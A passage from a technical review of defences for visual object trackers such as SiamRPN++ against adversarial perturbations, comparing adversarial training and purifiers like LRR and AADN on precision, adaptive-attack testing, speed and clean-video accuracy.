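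Training on single pairs prepares the tracker for a harsher template attack than it would face in a real video, because a template perturbation that has to fool the tracker on only one search region is easier to find than one that has to work for the whole video. For search regions, the training attack may be weaker than a real one, because a real attack builds up over many frames as the box drifts, while a training pair usually starts from a well-placed crop.

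### What retraining has achieved

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SiamRPN++ on a mixture of clean and perturbed images in three ways, using FGSM, PGD or the Cooling-Shrinking generator to make the perturbations. The table gives the ResNet-50 version's precision on OTB100 in per cent.

| Perturbations used in training | Clean | RTAA | IoU attack | Cooling-Shrinking | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
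| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| FGSM | 85.1 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| PGD | 81.8 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Cooling-Shrinking | 84.3 | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 |

Training on the Cooling-Shrinking generator helped most against that generator. All three versions helped against RTAA, but none helped against SPARK. All three also lost 6 to 10 points on clean video. The loss was smaller on UAV123, where PGD training left clean precision almost unchanged (79.4 compared with 79.5 per cent) and raised precision under RTAA from 41.2 to 55.6 per cent.

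These results look poor compared with LRR's, but the two defences were probably tested differently. Against a retrained tracker, RTAA and SPARK would naturally use the gradients of its new weights, and so account for the defence. When LRR is placed in front of a tracker, the same attacks use only the tracker's gradients and ignore LRR. Chen and colleagues do not say which weights the attacks used, so this is an inference from how the attacks work.

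Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *基于特征正则对抗训练的视觉跟踪对抗鲁棒性提升方法*, a study of feature-regularised adversarial training in the Journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, try to improve on ordinary retraining. Several of them had developed AADN. They start from the observation that the features of clean and perturbed images move apart at different scales of a convolutional network. A loss that pulls them together again could take the form

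L_feature = Σ_k ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖²,

where φ_k is the output of the network at scale k. The study uses its feature loss to guide the creation of training perturbations, in a framework designed for a tracker's two inputs. An attack that drives these features apart need not depend on any particular output head, which might help the method suit different trackers.

According to the abstract, the method performs best of those compared under adaptive attacks, loses little accuracy on clean video and transfers better between different kinds of tracker than earlier defences. The abstract also criticises purifiers for adding delay and doing poorly against adaptive attacks, although the same group had built one. The claim about transfer is harder to interpret than it is for AADN, because robust weights belong to one network, whereas a developer can place a U-Net in front of any tracker. Transfer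 might mean reusing a trained backbone in another tracker, or applying the same training method again.

### Did the attacker compute gradients through the defence?

The answer to this question affects the value of every result above.

| Defence | Gradients through the defence? |
|---|---|
| RTAA's defence | No |
| LRR, DISCO, DiffPure, resizing and JPEG | No |
| AADN | Yes, for two retrained generators; the IoU attack used only boxes |
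| SFPT | Not stated |
| SiamRPN++ fine-tuned by Chen and colleagues | Probably, since the tracker itself is the defence |
| Feature-regularised training | The abstract claims adaptive tests |

A purifier can look strong without this test because the attacker is solving the wrong problem. Let D be the purifier and ℓ the tracker's loss. An attacker who ignores the purifier follows the gradient ∇ℓ(x), but the tracker's actual loss on the purified frame is ℓ(D(x)), whose gradient is

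J_D(x)ᵀ·∇ℓ(D(x)).

The matrix J_D describes how each output pixel of the purifier changes with each input pixel. Changes that the purifier removes barely affect its output, so they have little weight in the full gradient. The attacker therefore builds the perturbation from changes that survive purification.

A purifier might halve an image by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and then enlarge it. A checkerboard that adds 10 units to one pixel and subtracts 10 from the next averages to zero in every block and disappears. If the squares are 8 pixels wide and line up with the blocks, almost the whole pattern survives. An attacker who ignores the resizing may well choose the fine pattern, which would make the defence look excellent. An attacker who accounts for the resizing would look for a broader pattern. The low-frequency noise of Hou and colleagues shows that broad patterns can badly disrupt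 trackers, though it was fairly visible. None of the defence studies above tested against it.

Some purifiers make the full gradient hard to compute. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. This obstructs the attacker's calculation, but harmful perturbations may still exist. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then test the result on the real defence.

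Diffusion purifiers for image classifiers can seem more robust than they are because they are difficult to attack. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), earlier adaptive attacks failed against them because the gradient vanished or exploded over the many diffusion steps, storing those steps took too much memory, and the random noise changed from run to run. *DiffAttack* deals with these problems and reports successful attacks. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) also question whether the usual white-box attacks are the most effective against diffusion purifiers, since those attacks were often designed to test adversarial training.

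LRR should be easier to attack than a diffusion purifier. It reconstructs each frame in a single pass through ordinary networks, so an attacker could compute gradients through it. It also uses recent frames, which would contain the attacker's perturbations if the attack ran throughout the video. LRR might withstand such an attack, but its published results don't include one.

AADN's results under adaptive attack are more credible, though they probably still overstate its robustness. Both gradient-based tests used generators, which attack every frame without further optimisation. In Liang and colleagues' tests on AVTrack, a retrained Cooling-Shrinking generator did far less damage than RTAA. Running RTAA with gradients computed through AADN would be a harder test.

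### Speed, cost and clean accuracy

On Wu and colleagues' hardware, SiamRPN++ took 9.4 milliseconds per frame alone and 14.7 milliseconds (68 frames per second) with both parts of AADN. On Chen and colleagues' hardware, the tracker took 16 milliseconds and LRR added 39. They describe LRR as running at about 25 frames per second, but that figure leaves out the tracker's own time. If the tracker and LRR run one after the other, they take 55 milliseconds per frame, or about 18 frames per second, which is too slow for ordinary live video at 30 frames per second.

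Chen and colleagues suggest saving time by skipping LRR on frames where the current box overlaps heavily with the previous one. They estimate that this would skip a quarter of the frames. An attacker might exploit the rule by moving the box so slowly that the overlap stays high and LRR is not applied.

Adversarial training adds no delay at run time, because the network keeps the same size, but it makes training take more computation. With a single gradient step per batch, as in AADN's training, every batch needs two forward and two backward passes instead of one of each. With ten steps, it needs eleven of each. The developer also has to repeat the work for each tracker, whereas a purifier can at least be tried on a new one without retraining.

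On clean video, LRR lowered SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 by 3.6 points, and AADN, cleaning both images, lowered it by 5.5. The three fine-tuned versions lost 6.3 to 9.6 points. Losses can be larger on other benchmarks. AADN reduced the tracker's expected average overlap on VOT2018 by almost 30 per cent. On VOT2019, fine-tuning with FGSM reduced it by 23 per cent and LRR by 5 per cent. These losses would affect nearly every video processed by a tracker that is rarely attacked.
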